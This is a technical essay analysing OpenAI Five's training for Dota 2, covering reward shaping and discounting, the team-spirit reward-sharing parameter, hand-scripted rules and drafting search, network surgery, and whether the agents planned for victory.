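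Discounting can lead training to favour a choice that is less likely to win, even if only the result is rewarded. For example, a team might be able to either win for certain in 20 minutes or launch an attack that ends the game in five minutes, with a 70% chance of winning. With a horizon of 840 seconds, +5 for a win and −5 for a loss, the certain win is worth 1.20 and the attack 1.40, so training would favour the attack. Potential-based rewards would not fix this, because they preserve the best policy for the discounted reward. AlphaStar's undiscounted reward would favour the certain win.

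### What happened when OpenAI rewarded only winning?

OpenAI ran two experiments without the extra rewards. In the full five-against-five game, Berner and colleagues compared an agent that was rewarded only for the result and had a horizon of one hour with an agent that had the usual reward and a horizon of 180 seconds. With the one-hour horizon, a decision 35 minutes before the end still gets 56% of the reward for winning.

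The agent rewarded only for winning reached a TrueSkill of 155. The team's hand-written bot, which could beat beginners but not amateurs, was rated at about 100, so the agent would beat it almost every time. But the agent needed far more games than the one with the shaped reward to reach a given level, and its rating stayed far below the 254 of the version that beat OG. When the team watched its games, it seemed weak in the opening but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end. We would expect this if the only feedback comes when the game is over, because that is half an hour or more after the opening moves.

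The other experiment used the simpler one-against-one version of Dota. OpenAI found that an agent rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly than usual, and its progress stalled for a while partway through training. It reached a TrueSkill of 70, the level of semi-professional players, compared with 90 for OpenAI's best one-against-one bot. These ratings are for one-against-one games, so they can't be compared with the rating of 155 above.

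Both experiments suggest that the extra rewards mainly sped up learning. The team was surprised that they were not necessary for learning to play competently. The StarCraft II researchers who tested the running score also tried rewarding only the result. This worked as well as a hand-written reward against weak built-in opponents, but relatively poorly against stronger ones.

OpenAI's two experiments don't show whether a win-only agent would eventually have caught up or would have played in a different style. The five-against-five experiment was also small, with runs that used about an eighth of Rerun's batch size (the amount of game data in each update). The two agents differed in horizon as well as reward, so the reward may not explain the whole gap between them. Changing the horizon was reasonable, though, because with a 180-second horizon a win-only agent would have received almost no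 feedback on most of the game.

This result is still very different from DeepMind's experiment without human data, where an agent also rewarded only for the game's outcome ended up below StarCraft's "very easy" bot. The win-only Dota agent had hand-written rules for buying items and choosing abilities, and its training games started from randomly varied conditions. Both make it easier to win by chance, so the comparison doesn't show that Dota is easier to learn.

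### Learning a skill that had no reward of its own

Good Dota players often walk in front of their own creeps to slow them down. This is called creep blocking, and it makes the two sides' creeps meet closer to the player's tower, where it is safer to fight. OpenAI taught this to its one-against-one bot with a special reward for blocking creeps.

Later, a team member left an agent training on a two-against-two version of the game while he was on holiday, to see how much it would gain from extra time. When he came back, it had learned to block creeps without any reward for doing so.

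The agent could still have learned creep blocking from the reward, since blocking makes it easier to collect gold and stay alive, and the shaped reward in the table covers both. It may also have helped the agent win. The case shows that we can't work out an agent's behaviour from a list of what it was rewarded for, because the agent can also learn skills that help it get those rewards. It also suggests that some of OpenAI's more specific rewards were substitutes for longer training.

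The agents could also cope with mistakes in the reward. Because of a bug, one early version received a large penalty for reaching level 25, but it still beat amateur teams. *jsevillamol's shortform*, an online post, offers this as tentative evidence against the common idea that optimising for a slightly wrong reward leads to disaster.

It is fairly weak evidence. Heroes reach level 25 only late in a game, if at all, so the bug would not have affected most of what the agent learned. OpenAI also fixed it together with several other bugs, including rare crashes, so we can't tell how much of the fixed version's improvement came from correcting the reward.

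### A better agent with the same reward

The best evidence that OpenAI Five's reward was not quite the same as winning came from an accident. Early in the project, the team varied team spirit, the setting for how much heroes share their rewards, hoping the network would explore both selfish and selfless styles of play. The software picked one of four values at random for each training game. The team represented each value to the network as a row of 128 numbers in a table, and the network learned these numbers during training, like the rest of its parameters.

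The team soon decided that this was not helping and stopped. But their method for modifying a partly trained network, which they called surgery, could not easily remove parameters. So they left the table in place and from then on fed the network the same row of 128 numbers in every game, which carried no information.

They also gave the network no extra abilities. Call the real observations $g_r$ and the leftover numbers $E$. The next layer of the network multiplies both by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a set of constants $B$:

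$$W[g_r, E] + B = W[g_r, 0] + \bigl(W[0, E] + B\bigr)$$

The part in round brackets stays constant during a game, so setting $E$ to zero has the same effect as choosing different values for $B$, which training could adjust anyway.

Much later, while trying to find out why a surgery had failed, someone on the team replaced the 128 numbers with zeros, and the agent won about 55% of games against the version from before the change. The gain was small, a little over one point of TrueSkill, but unexpected, because an arbitrary change to a well-trained network nearly always makes it worse. The team checked this by shifting the same numbers in random directions, and found that every such shift made the agent worse and only moving them towards zero helped.

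Berner and colleagues think ten months of training had not produced this improvement because the shaped reward stayed about the same even though the agent won more often. Training optimizes the reward, so it would not have pushed the agent in that direction.

The sizes of the rewards make this plausible. If we count a loss as −5, an agent that wins 55% of its games gets an average of 0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 5 = 0.5 per game from wins and losses. It would lose all of that if its heroes each collected about 230 less gold than the enemy's heroes around minute 20. For decisions made long before the end of the game, the discount makes the 0.5 even smaller. An agent could easily become slightly better at winning and slightly worse at collecting gold, and its total reward would hardly change.

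This explanation is still a guess. Training is noisy, so it might have missed such a small improvement even if the reward had gone up a little. Nobody on the team could explain why zero was a special value.

Two versions of OpenAI Five earned about the same reward, but one won more often. The reward tracked winning closely enough that training on it produced an agent that beat the world champions, but it did not reliably distinguish between strong policies with slightly different win rates. It is therefore more accurate to say that training selected OpenAI Five for earning shaped reward than for winning.

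## What did the team-spirit parameter do?

OpenAI Five's reward table set how much each event was worth, but OpenAI also had to decide how to divide the reward among the five heroes on a team. Suppose one hero kills a creep while the other four are elsewhere on the map. If only the killer gets the reward, it is clear whose action worked, but heroes have a reason to compete with teammates for gold. If all five get it, they have no reason to compete, but training reinforces whatever the other four happened to be doing. Working out whose actions deserve the reward is called the credit assignment problem. OpenAI's compromise was a number between 0 and 1 called team spirit, written τ.

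### How the reward was divided

Let $\rho_i$ be the reward that hero $i$ earns from the table, and $\bar\rho$ the average for the five heroes on its team. The hero then receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

Suppose one hero earns 1 and the others earn nothing, so the average is 0.2:

| Team spirit | The earner receives | Each teammate receives | Gain to teammates that makes up for giving up 1 |
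|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 12.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

The last column shows when a hero gains from a sacrifice. If a hero gives up 1 unit of its individual reward, its blended reward falls by $1 - 0.8\tau$. Each unit its teammates gain adds back $0.2\tau$, so the hero breaks even when they gain $5/\tau - 4$ in total.

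The five shares always add up to 1, so team spirit moves reward between teammates without changing the total. It has no effect on rewards that every hero receives in full, such as those for winning or destroying a tower.

Team spirit (τ) does change how rewards given to the whole team compare with a hero's own gains and losses. The lowest-valued towers in the table give every hero 2.25, and a hero loses 1 for dying. At τ = 0, such a tower is therefore worth a little over twice the penalty for dying. At τ = 1, a hero loses only 0.2 for its own death, so the tower is worth about eleven times the penalty (leaving out the gold and experience that the enemy gains from the kill). Raising team spirit therefore made heroes share their individual rewards and also made shared objectives count for more in each hero's decisions.

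### Why not share everything from the start?

Berner and colleagues wanted to end at τ = 1 so that each action would serve the whole team. They started with a lower value to reduce the variance of the gradient, or how much the training updates vary by chance. The lower value gave heroes clearer feedback on their own movement and fighting.

If the five heroes' rewards varied independently and by the same amount, the random variation in a hero's reward from its four teammates would be about 16% as large as that from its own results at τ = 0.3. It would be 89% as large at τ = 0.8 and twice as large at τ = 1. Training rescaled rewards to a standard size, so this ratio matters more than the fall in the earner's share from 1 to 0.2. The real figures would be different because heroes who fight together tend to gain and lose together.

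Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, describe the same dilemma for teams in general. Shared rewards get noisier as the team grows, while individual rewards are faster to learn from but can lead a team to settle for a worse result. They count a teammate's reward only from the moment the agent's action could first have affected it. Team spirit was cruder, since at τ = 1 a hero collecting gold in one corner of the map received a fifth of any reward a teammate earned in another, even if the hero could not have influenced that reward.

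### Schedules and the early-training experiment

In the early version that OpenAI described in June 2018, team spirit rose from 0 to 1 during training. For the version that beat OG, it rose from 0.3 to 1. Rerun, which OpenAI later trained from scratch, also began at 0.3. After about 13 days, when Rerun's TrueSkill had reached 210, OpenAI began raising team spirit to 0.8 over a day or two. OpenAI had planned to continue to 1, but Rerun caught up with OpenAI Five first. Early in the project, OpenAI also tried picking team spirit at random for each game, but soon gave this up.

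Berner and colleagues compared values of τ in small runs that covered roughly the first week of training, measuring how quickly each run reached a given TrueSkill. The run with τ = 0 was fastest up to about 125. Runs with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and 0.5 was the fastest to reach 150 and 175. The team could not repeat every run, and the ratings of identical runs typically differed by about 2 points, so small gaps between settings are weak evidence that one is better.

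This is decent evidence for starting team spirit low and then raising it. It doesn't show that τ = 1 is best for a strong agent, because the comparison stopped at a rating of 175 and the version that beat OG was rated 254. Berner and colleagues only hypothesise that it is, reasoning that τ = 1 optimises "the actual reward signal of interest".

Their reasoning is plausible but incomplete, because at τ = 1 each hero is trained on the team's average shaped reward, which is not the same as the team's chance of winning. Agents trained with a lower value could in principle win more games. Rerun became the stronger agent without τ going above 0.8, so full sharing was not needed to reach that level. But Rerun also trained in the final version of the environment from the beginning, so its success doesn't show which value of τ is better.

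### The Divine Rapier

Team spirit may have been connected to a failure involving the Divine Rapier, a valuable item that falls to the ground when its owner dies and can then be picked up by any ally or enemy. OpenAI Five first encountered the Rapier in November 2018, after five months of training, when team spirit was already 1. When OpenAI trained Rerun with every item available from the start, the agents began using Rapiers, and then their reward per game and TrueSkill both fell. OpenAI repeated the experiment without Rapiers, and the agents kept improving.

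Berner and colleagues suspect that the Rapier made rewards harder to predict. If a hero drops one and a teammate picks it up, the teammate may collect the gold and kills that the first hero would otherwise have earned. When team spirit is low, this greatly changes both heroes' rewards. At τ = 1, it doesn't matter which teammate earns the reward, so rewards are easier for the value function to predict.

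This can only be part of the explanation, because sharing rewards within a team does not reduce the loss when an enemy picks up the Rapier. OpenAI Five also had much more experience when it first encountered the item, which may have helped it cope. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to train a beginner with Rapiers at τ = 1 or introduce Rapiers to an experienced agent at a lower τ, but they report neither experiment.

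### Does sharing rewards help in other games?

Sharing can help a team find a good strategy as well as stop its members competing. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied this with two players and the formula

$$U_i = (1-\alpha)R_i + \alpha R_j$$

Here $R_i$ is a player's own reward and $R_j$ is its partner's. At α = 0.5 the two rewards count equally, which is the same as τ = 1 in a team of two.

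In a Stag Hunt, each player chooses between hunting a stag and gathering mushrooms. Suppose two hunters get 2 each, a gatherer always gets 1, and a lone hunter gets −2. A selfish player should hunt only if it thinks its partner is at least 75% likely to hunt too. If the player values its partner's reward as much as its own, the threshold falls to 37.5%, because its partner's loss from hunting alone now counts against gathering. Attacking a tower in Dota is somewhat similar, since it can go well with five heroes and very badly with one.

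Peysakhovich and Lerer found that agents that shared rewards were more likely to learn to hunt together. But in a five-player game where the result depended on whoever made the least effort, the agents coordinated poorly even when all five shared rewards. They also warn that sharing can slow learning when an agent has little influence on its partners' rewards, the same problem that led OpenAI to start with a low τ.

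In *Megaverse*, Petrenko, Wijmans and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of team spirit by training teams of two and four agents on eight tasks in a simulated 3D world, raising τ from 0 to 1 over the first billion steps. Sharing rewards had no effect or made results worse in every task except building a tower out of boxes. In that task, agents without team spirit competed to place boxes, and a team of four did worse than a single agent. Sharing improved the results of both team sizes. In tasks like searching a maze, agents could do well while ignoring each other, so sharing mostly made it harder for them to learn from their own actions.

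Full reward sharing isn't always best for the group, even when agents affect each other. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, gave each agent a mixture of its own reward, its team's average and the whole population's average. With some partly selfish mixtures, the population earned over 30% more reward than with full sharing.

*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) borrows social value orientation from psychology, where the term means how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. The researchers represented it as an angle, from 0° for a selfish agent to 90° for an altruistic one, and penalised an agent when the actual division of rewards differed from its target. An OpenAI Five hero at τ = 1, by contrast, has no preference about how its team's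 rewards are divided.

In one of their games, Cleanup, groups of five collect apples, which stop growing unless someone leaves the orchard to clean a river. These were the average total rewards:

| Population | Total reward in Cleanup |
|---|---:|
| All selfish (0°) | −10 |
| All aiming for equal shares (45°) | 1 |
| All altruistic (90°) | 564 |
| Varied, averaging 75° | 1,939 |

Results varied a lot between populations with the same settings, and in a second game the altruistic populations had the highest total reward. But in both games, a few agents in these populations received most of the reward while the rest did the work that made it possible. McKee and colleagues treat this as a failure because the agents became too specialised. The same division might be a good strategy in Dota, since only the team's result matters and human teams often give most of their gold to their strongest heroes.

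These results are hard to apply to OpenAI Five. Neither Cleanup study had an opposing team, and agents in both could gain by leaving the work to others. *Megaverse* used the same formula as OpenAI, but on much simpler tasks.

OpenAI also used one value of τ for all five heroes, whatever their role. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small two-agent game in which giving both agents the same reward weights yields −1.5625 at best, while well-chosen individual weights yield −1.5. Swapping those individual weights between the agents yields −1.75, so different weights only help if they suit what each agent can contribute. The weights in that game are for different objectives, not for an agent's own reward and its teammates', but the same could be true of team spirit.

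Researchers who train teams of language models still disagree about how to share rewards. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) argues that a shared reward can't separate the agents' contributions, and adds an estimate of each agent's. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains all its agents on one collective reward, without assigning individual credit. It cites earlier work on StarCraft benchmarks, in which agents that shared network parameters and learned by PPO from the team's reward alone did as well as those trained with more elaborate methods. OpenAI Five's training at τ = 1 was close to this setup.

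A shared reward doesn't have to be an average. In *s³* (2026), a team succeeds if at least one agent finds the right answer, and it gets a slightly smaller reward if it uses more text. The paper argues that averaging the agents' individual success would encourage them to solve the problem separately. Team spirit averaged the heroes' rewards, so even at τ = 1 a team could raise its reward by having each hero collect gold alone. The rewards for winning and destroying buildings made it worthwhile to work together.

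### Was OpenAI Five one agent or five?

The five copies of the network received almost the same information, because teammates in Dota share their vision of the map. An extra input indicated which hero each copy controlled. Each copy had its own memory and chose its own actions.

According to OpenAI's 2018 post, the heroes had no explicit communication channel. The final network did combine some information across the team. Before the memory layer, it replaced a quarter of the values in each copy's processed observations with the highest corresponding values across the five copies. This let each copy use the few observations that differed between heroes, such as each hero's previous action. The copies still had no access to each other's memories and could not coordinate a plan before acting.

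Because a separate copy of the network controls each hero, OpenAI Five differs from a single controller with five bodies. Suppose exactly one of two heroes should use a stunning spell, and each copy independently has a 50% chance of using it. Half the time, both or neither will use it, while a single controller could always choose exactly one. The copies could avoid this problem by learning a convention, such as having a particular hero always go first, since each copy has information about which hero it controls and who else is on the team.

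Heroes that share a network may still not cooperate, because their rewards can conflict. At τ = 0, training would make a hero more likely to take a creep from a teammate whenever doing so benefited that hero, even if it hurt the team overall. Setting τ to 1 removes this conflict by giving every hero the same reward.

OpenAI Five trained a single policy on the experience of all five heroes. During a game, that policy made decisions separately for each hero. The heroes could still coordinate well because they shared the same learned behavior and received nearly the same information.

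### Were the heroes selfless?

The professional Dota commentator William "Blitz" Lee, who played against an early version of OpenAI Five in 2018, said it felt like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy". This fairly describes how the team played, but it is weak evidence about the heroes' goals.

With high team spirit, a hero that gives up gold so that its teammates can gain more also increases its own reward. Even at τ = 1, its own gains count exactly as much as each teammate's. No value of τ therefore makes a hero "selfless" in Peysakhovich and Lerer's sense, since they reserve the word for α = 1, where an agent's own reward has no weight.

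The team-spirit parameter, τ, may have contributed little to some of the teamwork. Every hero received the full reward for a destroyed tower at any value of τ, so even heroes that shared no other rewards had a reason to attack together. Nobody asked Lee to compare versions trained with different values, so we don't know how much the parameter contributed to his impression.

The way the heroes divided gold is also hard to interpret as generosity. The 2018 version gave a lot of early gold and experience to support heroes, who usually get little in human games. In a later training run, OpenAI Five learned to concentrate resources on its strongest heroes. A shared reward can lead to either pattern, because training favours whichever division earns the team more reward.

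Team spirit was part of the calculation that produced OpenAI Five's training signal. Researchers' terms for such calculations make it easy to confuse a reward with a motive. For example, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) calls social value orientation an "intrinsic motivation", but defines it as a way of transforming an agent's reward.

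## How much of OpenAI Five was built by hand?

OpenAI's engineers wrote the reward and decided how heroes shared it, and they also scripted some of the heroes' decisions. This complicates OpenAI's June 2018 claim that its program had learned recognisable strategies with "no human data".

The claim is true in the narrow sense that the network started from random weights and never trained on replays. OpenAI had considered using replays. *More on Dota 2* (2017) mentions a collection of 5.8 million expert games and describes imitation as one well-established way to start on the five-against-five game.

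DeepMind made a similar claim about AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi by self-play. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) describes Gary Marcus's objection that AlphaZero did not start from a blank slate, because its designers' knowledge had gone into it. For example, it never had to discover tree search. The objection applies more strongly to OpenAI Five.

### Decisions the network never made

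Berner and colleagues list the rules that were still in place when OpenAI Five beat OG:

| Decision | How the rules worked |
|---|---|
| Which ability to improve | Each hero followed a fixed list, level by level |
| Buying consumable items, such as healing | The rules kept a set stock and replaced whatever a hero used, until a certain point in the game |
| Buying other items | Each hero bought items in a fixed order |
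| Which items to keep ready for use | A hero can use six items and carry three more in a backpack; the rules kept roughly the most valuable ones in use |
| Moving the courier, which carries items from the shop to the heroes | A state machine, meaning a set of modes with rules for switching between them |

Other rules removed actions that could not work, such as casting a spell that was still recharging. In the games against OG, this left the network with an average of about eight types of action at each step.

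The item lists relied on human expertise. Berner and colleagues thank Michael "Torte de Lini" Cohen, who wrote popular guides to what each hero should buy. According to WIN.gg's *Torte De Lini brings end to popular Dota 2 hero build guides*, OpenAI acknowledged that its bots used the guides in 2018 at The International, Dota's biggest tournament. The claim that OpenAI Five used "no human data" is therefore accurate only if such guides don't count as data.

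Berner and colleagues say in a footnote that OpenAI Five used data from human games only to vary heroes' item lists during training. The software randomly deleted items from a hero's list and inserted others, which it sampled according to how often people buy them for that hero. This was meant to prepare the network for opponents with unfamiliar items. In real matches, each hero used its standard list.

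Human opponents influenced the lists too. In 2017, the professional player Pajkatt beat OpenAI's one-against-one bot after buying an item called a magic wand unusually early. OpenAI added his purchases to the builds allowed in training and described its approach as self-play with small amounts of "coaching".

Most of the rules remained for historical reasons. OpenAI began by giving the network control of a few actions and gradually added more, but each addition risked the network quickly learning never to use the new action, or using it badly enough to disrupt everything else. The second problem occurred with buyback, which lets a dead hero pay gold to return immediately. At first the network used buyback worse than the rules had, and its whole strategy began adapting to games in which everyone misused it. OpenAI had to give the network control of buyback in a slowly growing share of training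 games.

OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed the rules, so we don't know how much they helped. They clearly weren't enough on their own, because OpenAI originally wrote the item lists and courier logic for its hand-written bot, which could beat only beginners. Berner and colleagues think the program could eventually have played better without the rules.

OpenAI Five learned its high-level strategy, although *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) claims that it was hard-coded. The network decided where heroes went, when they fought and which buildings they attacked, and its strategy changed during training. Early versions sought large fights and could not recover if they fell behind. Later versions avoided fights and gathered resources when they were losing.

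The rules could still affect strategy indirectly. Until August 2018, every hero had its own invulnerable courier, whereas in normal games each team shared one that could die. The couriers constantly delivered healing items, so heroes could keep attacking when human players would have had to retreat. OpenAI says this led to the program's "signature high-pressure playstyle". A viewer could easily have attributed the aggression to the reward or to self-play alone.

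### Changing the training games

OpenAI Five did not learn strategies from replays, so OpenAI varied the conditions of its training games to expose the network to more situations and make certain skills easier to discover. In July 2018, the company said it had taught the program many complex skills "simply by integrating new features and randomizations", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bots remove 'significant' match restrictions*.

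OpenAI adjusted the training games by hand to help the network learn to kill Roshan, the monster that guards the Aegis. Early in training, the heroes were too weak to kill it, and by the time they were strong enough, they had learned never to go near it. OpenAI therefore set Roshan's health in each training game to a random value between zero and its normal level. If every value was equally likely, a team that could do only a quarter of the damage normally needed could kill Roshan in about a quarter of games. It could then learn that the Aegis was valuable long before it could beat Roshan at full health. The network received Roshan's maximum health as an input, so it could also learn when an attack was too dangerous.

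The agents also had trouble with the lanes, the three paths that connect the bases. At one stage, they moved down a single lane as a group of five and fought anyone they met. This earned more reward in the short term, but they lost the resources in the other lanes. In response, OpenAI randomly assigned each hero to certain lanes and, until a randomly chosen time in the game, deducted 0.15 from its reward for every second it spent elsewhere. At the start of a game, a hero that spent a minute in the wrong lane lost 9 points of reward, as much as it earned for collecting 1,500 gold.

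The lane assignments strongly pushed the program towards the way people usually play, but they may have been unnecessary. Berner and colleagues compared training with and without them and found little benefit, perhaps because later changes to the system had already solved the problem. The comparison measured only skill, so the assignments could still have affected the program's style.

OpenAI also varied the heroes' starting level, gold, speed, armour and other properties. The evidence that this helped comes mostly from the one-against-one bot. In March 2017, an early agent could beat other bots but coped badly with human opponents, and it began beating people after OpenAI introduced these variations. Later, a test player kept beating the bot until OpenAI increased the variation. This evidence is encouraging but anecdotal, and the bot was improving in other ways at the same time.

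Each training game also used randomly chosen heroes. In small experiments on early training, using 80 heroes instead of 17 slowed learning by only about 20%.

### A separate program chose the heroes

The network trained with random teams, so it never learned to draft (choose heroes in turn before a match). OpenAI wrote a search program to draft instead.

The program used an extra output of the network that predicted the chance of winning. At the start of a game, the main difference between one match and another is which heroes are on each team, so the prediction from the first few frames is an estimate of how good the line-up is. With 17 heroes, the number of possible line-ups is

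$$\binom{17}{5}\binom{12}{5} = 6{,}188 \times 792 = 4{,}900{,}896$$

OpenAI calculated a prediction for every one in advance. The program then worked backwards from complete line-ups using minimax, a method that assumes the opponent will always make the choice that is worst for you. If $D$ is the set of picks so far and $P(D)$ is the predicted chance of winning with a complete line-up, the value of a draft is

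$$V(D) = \begin{cases} P(D) & \text{if both teams are complete} \\ \max_h V(D+h) & \text{if OpenAI Five picks next} \\ \min_h V(D+h) & \text{if the opponent picks next} \end{cases}$$

where $D+h$ is the draft after someone picks hero $h$. In the first game against OG, the estimate rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick.

The network learned these numbers from self-play, so they are estimates of the chance of winning when OpenAI Five controls both teams. They are not reliable estimates of its chance of beating people. For example, the program gave the hero Earthshaker a low value partly because the network was bad at using one of his spells, which a human player might use well.

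Still, drafting could matter a lot. OpenAI (2018) describes a demonstration match in which the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for OpenAI Five. The network predicted a 2.9% chance of winning, and the program lost. But good drafting does not explain all its wins against professionals. In January 2019, OpenAI Five beat the team SG Esports in two mirror matches, where both sides have the same heroes.

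The planner that chose OpenAI Five's heroes contributed to its victory over OG, along with the policy learned by self-play. The planner used what the network had learned, but OpenAI wrote the search, and no reward trained the policy to choose heroes.

### How OpenAI changed the network without starting again

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five in a single run from June 2018 to April 2019. During that time, OpenAI added heroes, items, actions and observations, and enlarged the network from 43 million parameters to 159 million. Dota itself also changed, with one new version arriving shortly before the match against OG. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than twenty "surgeries" to adapt the trained network to these changes.

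The aim was for the new network to behave exactly like the old one at first. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$, and the team wants to add new inputs $x'$, such as a timer for when the next creeps will appear. If the new weights start at zero, the result stays the same:

$$\begin{bmatrix} W & 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x \\ x' \end{bmatrix} = Wx$$

The new weights for the timer started at zero, and training could then change them if the timer was useful. Random weights would have added noise to the rest of the network, which would have made it play badly and caused large updates that destroyed what it had learned.

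This did not work when OpenAI doubled the size of the network's memory, because new units that started at zero would all have received identical updates and never learned different things. The team instead gave them small random weights, as large as possible without noticeably harming play. After each surgery, the team ran the system for several hours without updating the weights so that it could settle.

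People decided which changes to make, often after watching the program play. For example, it used to drop wards, items that reveal part of the map, in whatever direction the hero was walking. The team suspected this happened because one network output controlled both movement and ward placement, so they split the output into two copies that could learn separately.

Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019), in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, later automated part of this work by tracing which weights each input affects. In a test on the network that played OG, they added 12 inputs for each hero, and their method transferred 98.68% of the parameters.

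### Did the long training history matter?

Rerun, an agent that OpenAI trained from scratch, provides a test of how much OpenAI Five's skill depended on its training history. It reached a 98% win rate against OpenAI Five with about a fifth of the computing power.

This shows that the network did not need to go through ten months of changing rules and surgeries to become that strong. But Berner and colleagues point out that Rerun would have been impossible without what the team learned during those months. Rerun started with the final network design, scripted rules and training games, and with a simpler schedule of training settings based on what had worked before. The order of changes also mattered in at least one case, because agents that had the Divine Rapier available from the start got worse once they began using it.

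The long history may even have limited OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues report that it levelled off at a lower skill than an agent trained from scratch could reach, but they don't know how to prevent this. One possible explanation is loss of plasticity, where a network gradually becomes worse at learning from new data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (Nikishin, Oh and colleagues, 2023) tested for this in Atari games by freezing part of a trained network and adding fresh weights that initially left its predictions unchanged. In Phoenix, an agent that had stopped improving then doubled its score. In Assault, the fresh weights made no difference because the agent was failing to explore.

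Those agents used a different learning algorithm from OpenAI Five, which was trained with PPO. However, *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found the same problem in PPO-trained networks when their training conditions changed, as OpenAI Five's did repeatedly. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that temporary changes in training data can do lasting harm, and that repeatedly transferring the policy to a fresh network helps. OpenAI could have tested the explanation by trying this on OpenAI Five, but it did not report doing so.

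Other causes are also plausible. Surgery preserved the old policy's bad habits along with its skills. The team also experimented with training settings on the main run because separate tests were too expensive. In the last days before The International in 2018, they frantically changed the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and later nicknamed this kind of tuning "designing skyscrapers".

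By contrast, DeepMind says that training in its final AlphaStar run, the 2019 league, was fully automated and did not reuse agents from earlier experiments.

### Replays and rules have different effects

Both programs relied on human knowledge, but they used it in different ways:

| Problem | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| What to build or buy | The policy chose, after imitating people and practising human build orders | Rules followed fixed lists based on human expertise |
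| Discovering useful strategies | Human starting weights, the KL penalty and z | Random starting conditions, a weaker Roshan and lane assignments |
| Learning before the final result | Pseudo-rewards for following a human strategy | A shaped reward for things players consider good |
| Preparing for different opponents | A league whose agents began with human strategies | Random heroes and items, plus past versions of the agent |

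Human replays influenced every kind of action AlphaStar took, including how it moved units in battle, but reinforcement learning could override that influence. OpenAI Five's hand-written rules covered far fewer decisions, and training could not change them. For example, if the rules kept buying the wrong item for a hero, the network could not learn to buy a different one.

This makes some of OpenAI Five's behaviour easier to explain than AlphaStar's. When a hero buys a sensible item, it is following a list that people wrote. But OpenAI Five was unusually willing to attack with badly wounded heroes, and seemed to judge well when the risk was worth it. It can't have copied this from replays. It more likely learned it from the reward, its opponents and the design of its training games.

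## Did the trained agents pursue victory or repeat what had paid off?

If a recording of a game shows one of OpenAI Five's wounded heroes attacking and surviving, it fits two explanations. The network may have worked out that the attack would help its team win, or similar attacks may have earned reward so often in training that the network had simply become likely to make them.

### What each explanation predicts

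Suppose first that the agent aims at victory. It then has its own estimate of how likely it is to win after each action, and it picks roughly the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \hat{P}(\text{win} \mid s, a)$$

where $s$ is the current situation and $\hat{P}$ is an estimate that the network makes while it plays. The alternative is that the agent has only learned responses. Training raised the probability of actions that did better than predicted in similar situations, and the network can act on those probabilities without estimating anything.

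An agent that pursues victory and one that repeats what paid off choose the same moves in familiar positions. If besieging a tower won 60% of training games and retreating won 40%, both besiege. But suppose an opponent finds a defence that cuts the siege's success rate to 20%. The agent pursuing victory retreats once its estimate of the siege's chances accounts for the new defence, while the other may keep besieging until further training changes its response.

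Learned responses can depend on thousands of inputs and on the network's memory of the game so far. They can also carry over between similar actions. OpenAI Five represented each action as a row of numbers, and Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) found in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* that the rows for actions with similar uses grew more alike during training. A response learned with one item could therefore partly transfer to another.

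An agent may also plan for a nearer goal than victory, so evidence of planning doesn't show that it aimed to win. It could plan how to take a tower and have no representation of winning, just as the CoinRun agent skilfully dodged obstacles on its way to the wrong place.

| Situation | Agent that aims at victory | Agent with only learned responses |
|---|---|---|
| The team can win now or collect a lot of gold first | Wins now, unless waiting is safer | Does whatever earned more in similar positions |
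| The usual attack has stopped working | Changes its plan once it can tell | Repeats the attack |
| A researcher alters the network's internal estimate of winning | Plays differently | Plays the same way |

### Where the programs calculated a chance of winning

AlphaStar's value function for the win reward explicitly estimated the game's result, but the program used its value functions only in training, not to choose moves. During a match, it used just 55 million of its 139 million weights. In OpenAI Five, the memory layer fed both the action outputs and the value function. The program sampled an action from the action outputs without comparing the values of the alternatives.

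Only OpenAI Five's hand-written draft program, which compared chances of winning, clearly chose its actions to win. The design did not make the network do the same comparison when it moved a hero.

That doesn't rule out planning, because a network can learn to do things internally that its designers never built in. Neither program's designers gave it a hierarchy of goals and subgoals either, yet both programs played long games well.

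### Giving up gold now for something later

According to OpenAI's 2018 post, the program repeatedly gave up its own safe lane, where its heroes could collect gold with the least danger, to control the enemy's. This moved the fighting to a part of the map that was harder for the opponents to defend. A program that only went for the nearest gold would not give up its safe lane.

Berner and colleagues tested longer horizons on a skilled agent that had trained with a horizon of 180 seconds. They resumed its training with several horizons, including the original one for comparison. The longer horizons produced agents that won more often against the starting agent. The gains became smaller but continued up to the longest horizons tested, 6 to 12 minutes.

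The horizon formula shows how large a change this was. The table gives the weight that a reward carries for a decision made some minutes earlier:

| Horizon | Reward 6 minutes later | Reward 12 minutes later |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 minutes | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 6 minutes | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 12 minutes | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Berner and colleagues conclude that the system could learn actions that maximise rewards 6 to 12 minutes in the future. This describes well what training could reinforce, but it is weaker evidence that the agent thought 12 minutes ahead when it acted.

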